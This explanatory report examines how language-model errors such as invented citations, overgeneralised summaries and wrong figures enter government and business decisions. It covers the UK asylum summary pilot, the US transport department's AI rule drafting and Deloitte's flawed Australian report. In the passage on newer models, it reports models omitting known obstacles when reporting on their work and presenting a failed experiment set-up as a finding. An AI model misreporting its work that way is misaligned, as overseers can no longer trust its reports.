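# Language-model output in government policy and business decisions: how errors cause harm, who answers for them, and what limits the damage

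## How model output enters official and business decisions

A large language model, or model for short, is a computer program that takes a user's words and produces a likely continuation. It can draft, summarise, classify and answer questions this way. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot run on these models. Government departments use them to write policy, condense evidence and sort cases, and companies use them to advise managers and deal with customers. Some of the output is wrong, and some of the errors get past the people whose job is to check it and end up in a published document, a ruling on someone's benefits or a promise to a customer.

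In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) sixteen days after its publication, according to the law firm Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an article from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, reports that at least six of the draft's 67 academic citations led to research that did not exist. Cabinet had already approved the draft for public comment. IT-Online reported that the minister thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, so the model's role is an inference.

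### Why a model can state falsehoods fluently

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal settings until it predicts each next word well. During post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Pretraining favours plausible text, which is often but not always true. A hallucination is model output that presents something false or non-existent as fact.

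In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why language models produce false facts. They asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known, and got three different dates, all wrong. The same model would hardly ever misspell "birthday", because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. No such pattern links a person's name to their date of birth.

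The proof uses the model's own probabilities to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. Any statement the model rates as more probable than a fixed threshold counts as true. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. Where the facts follow no pattern, sorting fails often, so false output must be common too. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if every sentence it trained on was true. Many of the facts a policy paper needs are arbitrary in the same way, such as who wrote a specialist article or the budget of a small programme.

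Post-training should remove such errors, and it removes many, but most of the tests developers use work against it by rewarding guesses. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under this scoring, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, the same guess would average 0.3 − (0.7 × 3), or −1.8 points, and guessing would beat abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

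Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, later measured this incentive by giving 4,326 factual questions to four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced errors but also lowered the share of correct answers, so a developer trying to maximize that share, the usual headline score, would leave the safeguard out. When the researchers stated in each question that an error would lose three points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to everything.

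Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, and training on their preferences can reward a plausible fabrication over an admission of ignorance. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). If an official signals the conclusion she hopes for, a model may therefore give her that conclusion and reasons to support it.

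Whether developers could ever eliminate hallucination depends on the definition. The same review cites a proof that no model can match the truth on every possible input, but under that definition a refusal to answer counts as a mismatch. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. In practice, developers have to decide how often a model should decline. Connecting the model to a search engine helps, though Kalai and colleagues point out that the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

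### Five things the output can become

The risk from a piece of model text depends on how an organisation uses it. The United States International Trade Commission, a small federal agency, lists several ordinary uses in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). Staff use AI to write first drafts of documents and briefings, summarise long reports, and categorise and prioritise incoming email.

A draft is text that a person expects to revise and sign, and a careful reader can find its errors on the page. A summary of evidence is harder to check because people use it in place of the original documents, which they may never open. A label on a case, such as "urgent" or "ineligible", reduces a whole file to a word or two and usually omits the reasons. Advice goes to someone with the power to decide, such as a manager who asks the model whether to close a branch and receives a recommendation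 with arguments. An action takes effect without any further human step, as when a customer-service program issues a refund or tells a traveller which fare rules apply.

These uses overlap. A draft that nobody edits becomes the final document, and a label that officials always follow becomes the decision. US federal policy on AI of all kinds has had to distinguish between influencing a decision and determining it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes how the Biden administration required extra disclosure for sensitive systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration narrowed the test to systems that form its "principal basis". Agencies then dropped the special designation from 32 systems, in more than half the cases because agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision.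 Some of the 32 helped the FBI triage threats. An official may still make the final decision in such a case, but the software has influenced which threat she looks at first.

### How many officials and managers use these tools

Most official counts cover AI of all kinds, so they are an imperfect guide to the use of language models. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports separately on generative AI, which includes language models and other tools that produce text or images. It found that 64% of member countries used generative AI in government for at least one purpose. Twenty of 36 countries used it to assist staff, 15 to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 to help draft policy documents. The data describe 2023 and 2024 and omit the United States and Germany, so current use is probably higher.

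American agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025, up 69% from 2024 by Brookings' count. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total. It also reports that agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of the listed uses. Generative AI uses grew faster than other AI uses in the latest years for which auditors counted them separately. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found 32 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* recorded 545 uses at 59 organisations, twice the previous total. Generative AI was the most common type, and policy work was among the common areas of use.

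Counting the uses of AI does not show how many people rely on them. In Britain's civil service survey of autumn 2025, which drew almost 344,000 responses, 27% of officials said AI saved them at least an hour a week, rising to 57% at the science and technology department (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). A Google-sponsored poll of 3,335 public servants in ten countries found that over 70% used AI (Castro, 2026, *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*). The two results are compatible because people can use AI without saving an hour a week. Inventories also miss informal use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) interviewed 31 people across eight public administrations and found that civil servants often experiment with commercial tools outside official channels. When they do, their department may be unable to tell later whether a model wrote a given passage.

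Estimates of AI use in business depend on which firms are counted and how they are weighted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 19.8% of American firms used AI in early May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with 250 or more employees and 33.9% in finance and insurance. Because most firms are small, the overall figure understates the share of people who work at firms using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the same bureau, found that 18% of firms used AI over the preceding winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 45% applied it to strategy and business development, and two-thirds used it only to assist with tasks and not to replace them.

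In August 2026, 32% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker. Use rises with seniority, so the people who make the most far-reaching decisions use AI most often. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports frequent use by 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of employees without managerial duties in the second quarter of 2026.

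### Seven kinds of error

Hallucination is the best-known failure, but several others matter as much in office work. The examples below are made up and all concern a city considering a subsidy for home insulation.

| Kind of error | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | The draft cites a 2021 journal article on insulation and winter deaths. Nobody wrote such an article. |
| Real source misreported | The draft cites a genuine evaluation for a fall in gas use. The evaluation found no clear change. |
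| Overgeneralised summary | A trial in 200 pensioners' flats becomes "insulation improves health". |
| Omission | A summary of the public consultation leaves out the tenants' warning that landlords will raise rents. |
| Wrong number | A cost of 1.4 million becomes 14 million. |
| Undefined criterion applied inconsistently | Staff ask the model to flag "vulnerable households" without defining them. It flags one single parent and passes over another in the same position. |
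| Reason made to suit the user | An official who wants to refuse an application asks for grounds and gets them. A colleague who wants to approve the same application gets grounds for approval. |

Reviewers need different methods to find these errors. They can expose an invented source within minutes by looking up the reference. A misreported source passes that check because the work exists, so someone has to read it to find the error. Omissions are harder still to find, because every sentence in the summary may be true, and the reviewer has to go back to the consultation responses to see what is missing. Inconsistent labels become visible only when someone compares many cases side by side. A reason made to suit the user can look entirely sound to that user, who is usually the person reviewing it.

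### From request to correction

An error's path has six stages: request, output, review, decision, consequence and correction. The problem can start with the request, if an official leaves a key term undefined or hints at the answer she wants. The model then produces its output, which may be wrong. Someone may review it, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which is called automation bias. An error that passes review and reaches a published document, a decision or an action is an escaped error. The consequence may be that someone loses money, a right or their reputation. Correction requires someone to notice the error and someone with the authority to reopen the matter.

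Two rates govern the middle of this chain. The error rate is the share of outputs, or of checkable claims within them, that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers catch before use. The expected number of escaped errors is

outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to help write 50,000 letters a year. If 2% of the letters contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those, 200 wrong letters go out each year. If the office doubles its output without hiring reviewers, that number will probably more than double, because reviewers will have less time per letter and are likely to catch a smaller share of the errors.

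Scale also changes the pattern of errors. One badly written instruction can cause a model to get the same type of case wrong in every office that uses it, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets only her own files wrong. A uniform error is easier to trace, and a single change to the instruction may fix it, but someone has to notice it first.

An error that gets past checks also matters more if no one can undo it. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up load limit for an elevator. A government department can replace a false citation in a consultation draft before the policy takes effect. It can also repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but not always in time to prevent an eviction.

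Much then depends on whether the affected person can object. To do so, she has to learn of the decision, see a reason she can dispute, and have somewhere to take the complaint. Only 8 of 36 countries told the OECD that they had feedback or complaint mechanisms for citizens affected by government AI. In the United States, Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. The safeguards may still exist, but claimants have little information about them. A claimant may not know that her file carries a wrong label, whereas a company director who receives a poor summary can ask for the original report and postpone the vote.

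## How often the output is wrong, and whether the time saved is worth it

How often language models are wrong depends on the model, the task and what researchers count as an error, which may be a false claim, a faulty summary or a failed assignment. Even a model that gets only 1% of its claims wrong can make at least one error in about half of its long reports. Published error rates also go out of date quickly, because developers often replace a model before anyone has finished a careful trial of it.

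### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, has published both an error rate and a time saving for a tool that uses a language model to condense asylum interview transcripts into short summaries. Caseworkers decide claims partly by reading these transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the tool. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the tool used a GPT-4-based model, so the results concern technology now several generations old.

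The pilot ran in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. Sixty caseworkers had the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each phase. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and withdrew them, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation doesn't break down the 9% by seriousness, so a summary with one wrong date would count the same as one that garbled the whole claim.

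Caseworkers using the tool got through a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without it. The caseworkers logged their own times, covering 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. These logs leave out the specialists' time, which could be substantial because checking a summary for gaps means reading the transcript, the work the tool is meant to shorten.

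The Home Office concluded that the tool neither improved nor damaged the quality of decisions. Its quality reviewers had checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar share of each. But specialists had already withdrawn the faulty 9% of summaries, so the result applies only to caseworkers who receive vetted summaries. Nobody tested what caseworkers would do with the faulty ones. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the relevant passage. Even after the vetting, 23% of the 26 users who answered the survey, probably six people, said they were not fully confident in what they read.

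A second tool answered caseworkers' questions about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries by searching the department's policy notes. It saved more time, 37 minutes per case, and it did supply references. The Home Office published no error rate for this tool, but 79% of survey respondents were confident that its answers reflected the notes accurately. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because users can also be confident in a fluent wrong answer.

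The faults may affect some applicants more than others. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds to the risk of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test every group. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister repeated the 9% figure and said the department had not yet rolled out the summary tool.

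### When a summary claims more than its source

A summary can mislead without inventing any facts if it makes a narrow finding sound general. To measure how often this happens, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten models write 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, then compared each summary with its source. They looked for three changes: turning a result about a trial's participants into a claim about patients in general, moving a finding from the past tense to the present (so that a treatment that "lowered" risk in one sample "lowers" it everywhere), and turning a finding into a recommendation.

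One of the original conclusions was that a diabetes drug, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A model summarised this as the drug being an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and the word "safe" had no basis in the conclusion.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of at least one of these kinds. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. The count was 89 for Meta's Llama 3.3, 40 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Anthropic's older Claude 2. Most of the newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025, did worse than the older ones. This may be because training on human raters' preferences favours broad claims as well as confident ones.

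Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised ChatGPT-4o's count from 65 to 80 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24, so officials who add this instruction to their requests cannot assume it will help. Turning down the setting that controls randomness in a model's output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chatbot websites don't offer this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries of 100 of the medical articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain broad conclusions. The odds that a model's summary contained one were nearly five times the odds for an expert's. Five times the odds is less than five times the frequency. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about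 55% of the models' would have.

This comparison probably overstates the gap in government work. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a generalist official summarising a medical paper to a deadline may well do worse. Earlier research found that scientists and science reporters often exaggerate findings too. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted every broader claim as an overgeneralisation without checking whether the wider evidence supported it, and describing a study's results in the present tense is sometimes justified. But the limits that a summary leaves out are often crucial to a minister deciding whether to fund a treatment. A trial in one age group over 26 weeks may be a poor reason to pay for the drug for everyone indefinitely.

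### What newer models still get wrong

Models are still unreliable when they answer from memory. Kalai and colleagues gave one point for each right answer and took off three for each wrong one. The four models scored below zero, which means that more than a quarter of their answers were wrong. Such tests favour obscure facts, and the error rate should be much lower when the model is given the relevant document, as it usually is in an office.

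In OpenAI's GDPval test of 2025, experts compared whole pieces of office work by models and by professionals without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector and did particularly well on government tasks. But each task came with a clear brief and all the necessary files, and the experts were stating a preference between two documents, so they could prefer the better one even if both contained errors.

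Results are worse when the model has to find the relevant material itself. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built projects out of thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, every model scored below 50%.

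Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work and graded them against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on response length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A policy analyst who read only the write-up would have come away with a false belief about those models because of a mistake in the set-up.

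A month later, Epoch tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's scores measure how much of the work a person would still have to redo, not how often a model makes false claims. A cluttered chart, for example, fails a criterion without misinforming anyone. For some tasks, very little now needs redoing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group has partly automated that step.

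Consistency matters as well as average quality. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test on real spreadsheets and reports, in which GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. It got each of the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so the share of all answers that were wrong was between 7.5%, if it failed each of those questions once, and 37.5%, if it failed them every time. An office normally asks a question once, and a user cannot tell from one answer whether the model would give the same answer again.

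OpenAI estimates that the share of two- to four-hour research assignments its agents (models that carry out a task in many steps) completed without help doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. In the same assessment, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI put the success rate at 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analytical ones. It also warned that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

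The kinds of errors that remain seem to be changing. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay by an early user of the model in the newsletter One Useful Thing, says the model's gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. In the Artificial Analysis test, weaker models missed files or returned unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

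A lower error rate may help less than it appears to if the remaining errors are harder to see. Suppose an office has 1,000 summaries, 9% of them faulty, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones, so 27 get through. A better model then halves the error rate to 4.5%, but its faults are subtler and reviewers catch only 40% of them, so 27 still get through.

### From a single claim to a whole document

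A small error rate per claim becomes a large one per document. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that a document with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The South African draft policy had 67 academic citations. If each citation has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one bad citation is 1 − 0.99⁶⁷, or about 49%. To have a 95% chance of a list with no bad citations, a department would need an error rate of about 0.08%, or roughly one citation in 1,300.

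In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands one table may get every figure from it wrong, and an official who does not look up one reference has probably not looked up the rest. The same total number of errors is therefore concentrated in fewer documents, with several in each. If each citation had an independent 1% chance of being false, a list like the South African one, with at least six false citations, would turn up about once in 17,000 documents. Either the error rate for that document was far above 1% or the false citations had a common cause. A reader who finds one invented source has good reason to check all the others.

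How much a single error matters depends on the document. The legal benchmark in OpenAI's November results gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, however good the rest is. That rule is harsh for an internal briefing but about right for a published policy, because readers who find one invented source stop trusting the rest.

### What an escaped error may cost

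Whether the time saved is worth the errors depends on the expected loss:

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *c*.

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *c* the average harm from an undetected error. Suppose the Home Office used its summary tool on 1,000 cases without the specialists, and caseworkers noticed 70% of the faulty summaries. The 70% is an assumption, and research on how people check machine output suggests it is too high. At a 9% error rate, the tool would produce 90 faulty summaries, and caseworkers would miss 27. At 23 minutes a case, it would save 383 hours. The department would benefit overall only if the average undetected error did less harm than the loss of 383 ÷ 27, or about 14, staff hours.

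The tool breaks even when each undetected error takes up *t* ÷ (*e* × (1 − *d*)) of staff time, where *t* is the time saved per output. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of cases, so a tool that loses time on the average case loses more in total as its use spreads. The table gives the threshold in staff hours for a saving of 23 minutes per output.

| Share of summaries that are faulty | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 90% |
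|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8.5 | 14 | 43 |
| 4.5% | 17 | 28 | 85 |
| 1% | 77 | 128 | 383 |

The 14-hour figure is slightly too high because it counts time saved on the 63 faulty summaries that the caseworker catches, and a rejected summary saves no time. Without them, the saving falls to 359 hours and the break-even point to about 13 hours per missed error. If the specialists came back and spent ten minutes on each summary, they would use up 167 of the 383 hours. Even if they caught all 27 remaining faults, their review would save time overall only if each missed error would otherwise take up more than about six hours. At 23 minutes per summary, the review would use up the whole saving.

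The calculation also understates the tool's value because it assumes that caseworkers who read the transcript themselves never miss anything, and people reading 50 pages under pressure do. Suppose unaided caseworkers overlook something important in 2% of cases. They would make 20 such errors in 1,000 cases, so the tool would add only seven, and it would save time overall as long as each added error took up less than about 55 hours. If the unaided rate were 3%, the tool would both save time and reduce errors. The Home Office did not measure the unaided rate, so nobody can work out how many errors the tool adds or prevents.

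The average loss per error also hides who is harmed. For example, 26 of the 27 escaped errors might each take half an hour to fix, or 13 hours in all, while the last leads to the wrongful refusal of someone who then faces deportation to a country where she is in danger. The tool still breaks even on paper as long as the refusal is counted as a loss of no more than the remaining 370 hours, about ten weeks of one caseworker's time. Few people would accept that as a measure of the harm to her. The department keeps the time saved, which does not help her unless someone reopens her case.

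Other applicants may benefit, since quicker reviews can shorten the wait for an asylum decision, and waiting is itself harmful. That is a reason to use the tool, but also to compare it with other ways of saving the same 23 minutes, such as a summary with references to the transcript, which would let caseworkers check a doubtful sentence at once. Some interviewees told the Home Office that they had saved little time because the references were missing.

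Legal challenges could reduce the time saved. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reported on a legal opinion that both Home Office tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than only indexing existing documents. According to the opinion, its findings could help applicants challenge decisions in which officials used the tools. One contested case can easily take more than 14 hours of officials' and lawyers' time, even if the department wins.

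Saving one person time may also create work for someone else. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 American workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and a Stanford laboratory. Forty percent had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month, and they or a colleague had to redo the task. BetterUp and the laboratory estimated the lost productivity at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000. A trial that relies only on users' estimates of the time they save will miss this extra work.

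### Regulations that are "good enough"

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its employees how Google's Gemini could draft federal regulations. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public document in which an agency proposes a rule. Another attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

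Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. According to notes of a January meeting, he said that the department wanted "good enough" and did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

There is a serious case for his position. Complex regulations take months and sometimes years to write, and while a safety rule waits, the hazard it addresses keeps hurting people. A model's draft does not bind anyone. Staff revise it, the White House reviews it, and the public can usually comment before the agency makes it final. Much of the text around a rule is routine, and the presenter reportedly dismissed most of it as "word salad". If a model wrote the routine passages, experts would have more time for the difficult ones. Some critics accept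 part of this. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that trying the tools would make sense, with a lot of scepticism, and Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, grants that AI can help regulators.

The case depends on staff checking the drafts, and the plan would strain those checks. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", which means more rules to read, with fewer people to read them. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. The presenter showed little concern about hallucinations because he expected staff to catch them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread the machine's output.

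Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that the explanation accompanying a rule contains 500 checkable claims and the model gets 0.5% of them wrong. The document would contain two or three errors on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 92%. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to open each source and compare it with the claim, she would spend 83 hours on the document, or about two working weeks. She could finish one rule within 30 days, but not several in the same month. Generating the draft in 20 minutes saves writing time but doesn't reduce checking time. Checking may even take longer than it would if an expert had written the passage herself, because she would already know where her facts came from.

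Staff also objected to the idea that the explanatory text is filler. Agencies use it to give their reasons, and federal law requires rules to rest on reasoned decision-making. Ascher points out that courts check rules for errors of fact and logic. An agency that loses in court may have to start again, which would take far more time than the draft saved. Experts also discover problems by writing. An engineer drafting a rule on pipeline valves may notice that two of its requirements conflict. If she starts with a finished paragraph, she has less reason to work through the logic that would have exposed the conflict.

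The most important objection is the harm an escaped error could do. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air, stop gas pipelines from exploding and prevent trains with toxic cargo from derailing. Mike Horton, a former acting head of AI at the department, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write its rules and warned that people would get hurt. No realistic number of drafting hours saved could make up for one derailment. "Good enough" is a sensible standard for a first outline or an internal briefing, where a mistake takes an hour to fix. For the binding text of a safety rule, the potential harm, *c*, is so large that *e* × (1 − *d*) has to be close to zero.

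Part of this account comes from notes and staff recollections, and the department did not answer ProPublica's request for comment. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to lead a wider federal effort, and one called the claim marketing. A staff member who had been briefed said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. The reporting gives no error rate for Gemini's drafts or for rules people wrote unaided. The department could measure both by giving the same topics to teams with and without the model, then having specialists count the mistakes without knowing which team wrote which draft. If it also recorded all the hours each team spent, including checking, it could see whether the model saved time.

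## Invented sources in policy documents and consultants' reports

The US Department of Transportation expected its staff to catch whatever Gemini made up, but writers and reviewers elsewhere have missed even invented sources, which ought to be the easiest errors to catch. Since May 2025, false citations have appeared in an American government report on children's health, two reports that governments bought from the consulting firm Deloitte, a European agency's threat reports, South Africa's draft AI policy and the research papers behind a new Scottish school curriculum. People outside these organisations found most of the errors, usually after publication.

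### From a draft claim to a printed footnote

The fullest account of how this happens comes from Australia. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. This was an assurance review, which gathers evidence on whether a system is fit for its purpose. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a Final Report on 4 July.

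In a letter included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte said its staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own tool built on OpenAI's models, just before publication. Staff gave the tools a complete source list and the draft citations, and told them to complete the citations according to a style guide. They also used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case.

Authors often write a claim first and look for a reference afterwards. This habit predates language models, but a person who searches for a source and finds none knows that it is missing. A model asked to complete the citation tends to supply a plausible author, title, publisher, year and page numbers instead. Titles and page numbers are arbitrary facts, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues asked about, so a plausible answer is often false.

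An invented citation looks right because much of it is right. Deloitte's report repeatedly cited a book that Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, with exact page numbers and a listing of Federation Press, 2021. Crawford is a real legal scholar, and Federation Press did publish her book on the rule of law and the Australian constitution.

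Invented citations can get through review when nobody looks up the source. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) includes an email that an official sent to Deloitte three days before the Final Report was due. She listed 12 problems with the footnotes and references, of which nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. She had evidently clicked on the links, but the Crawford citations had none, so this kind of check missed them. Deloitte's own staff also reviewed the tools' output, and the firm later said that they had corrected some errors and missed others.

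Publication then makes the reference more credible, because readers assume that somebody checked it. Later authors can cite the official report without going back to the original source. For example, NSEAD's *Expressive Arts Curriculum Background and Evidence Paper provides evidence and advocacy* recommended one of the Scottish curriculum papers to art teachers as a comprehensive round-up of research. Nobody has established that the Scottish paper contained invented references, but an invented reference would spread in the same way.

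Deloitte's explanation is incomplete, because formatting a correct source list should not add books to it. Deloitte did not say in its letter whether the list already contained false or partial entries or the tools altered good ones. Two other footnotes in the Final Report ended in fragments of web addresses joined by plus signs, like those left when someone copies an answer from ChatGPT's web search. These fragments suggest, but do not prove, that a model helped find some of the sources as well as format them.

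### Invented, garbled and misused sources

After a journalist exposed the first errors, the employment department checked the references one by one. Its list for the Final Report has about 140 entries, and the checker marked about a third of them for review. In roughly 20 cases, the checker could not find the cited work or section of law. Most of the other marked entries cited real works but got details wrong. One footnote credited an accounting article to Michael Vasarhelyi and Miklos Alles, swapping their first names. Another attributed a report to the wrong Senate committee.

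The check was inconsistent. Deloitte had given the wrong number for an ombudsman's report in five footnotes, and the checker flagged three and passed the other two as accurate. The list also records only whether each work existed and whether its details were right, not whether it supported the sentence it was cited for.

Both faults can occur in one footnote. The Final Report cited an article by Terry Carney, a scholar of welfare law, to support a recommendation to rebuild the computer system from modular parts. The footnote gave the right journal, volume and year but a title that does not exist. The journalist pointed out that Carney argues in the article against imposing excessive conditions on people who claim benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic", arguing that Carney objected to rigid, one-size-fits-all systems and that a modular design would leave more room for human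 judgment.

Deloitte argues from Carney's premises that its proposal would meet Carney's concern. The argument may be right, but a reader who saw only the footnote would think that Carney had made it.

The most serious invention, in the main text, was a quotation attributed to a federal judge, ruling that officials must have evidence before they decide that someone owes a debt. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a 2019 court order, which contains neither the words nor those paragraphs. The report also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case number of an unrelated migration dispute. A quoted ruling has legal force only if the judge made it, so a claimant who relied on this quotation in an appeal would have had no such ruling to show the tribunal.

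Misused sources turn up in academic work too. Education Uncovered's *Nuffield-funded research paper on England's school accountability system appears riddled with errors* describes a paper whose references are unrelated to the topics they are linked to. The outlet presents the paper as a possible cautionary tale about AI, so the use of a model is an inference.

### What Deloitte admitted and repaid

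Deloitte's account changed as other people found more errors. On 22 August 2025, the day the journalist asked about four sources, the firm assured the department that the mistakes were limited to footnotes and the reference list. It planned to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. Five days later the journalist asked about the false quotation, which was in neither the footnotes nor the reference list. On 26 September Deloitte acknowledged errors in its summary of the court case and sent corrected versions of both documents.

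The firm was also slow to tell its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, about the role of AI. In its letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had produced the inaccurate citations and said it had told the employment department about the cause. The employment department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) include the reply of Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, who wrote that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. She asked the firm to correct the record.

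The department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the benefit system's computer code, and Deloitte disclosed this in the corrected report. In its list of changes, Deloitte mentioned no similar disclosure about the tools that worked on the citations and the court summary. Readers of the corrected report would therefore learn about the approved use of AI, but not necessarily about the use that caused the errors.

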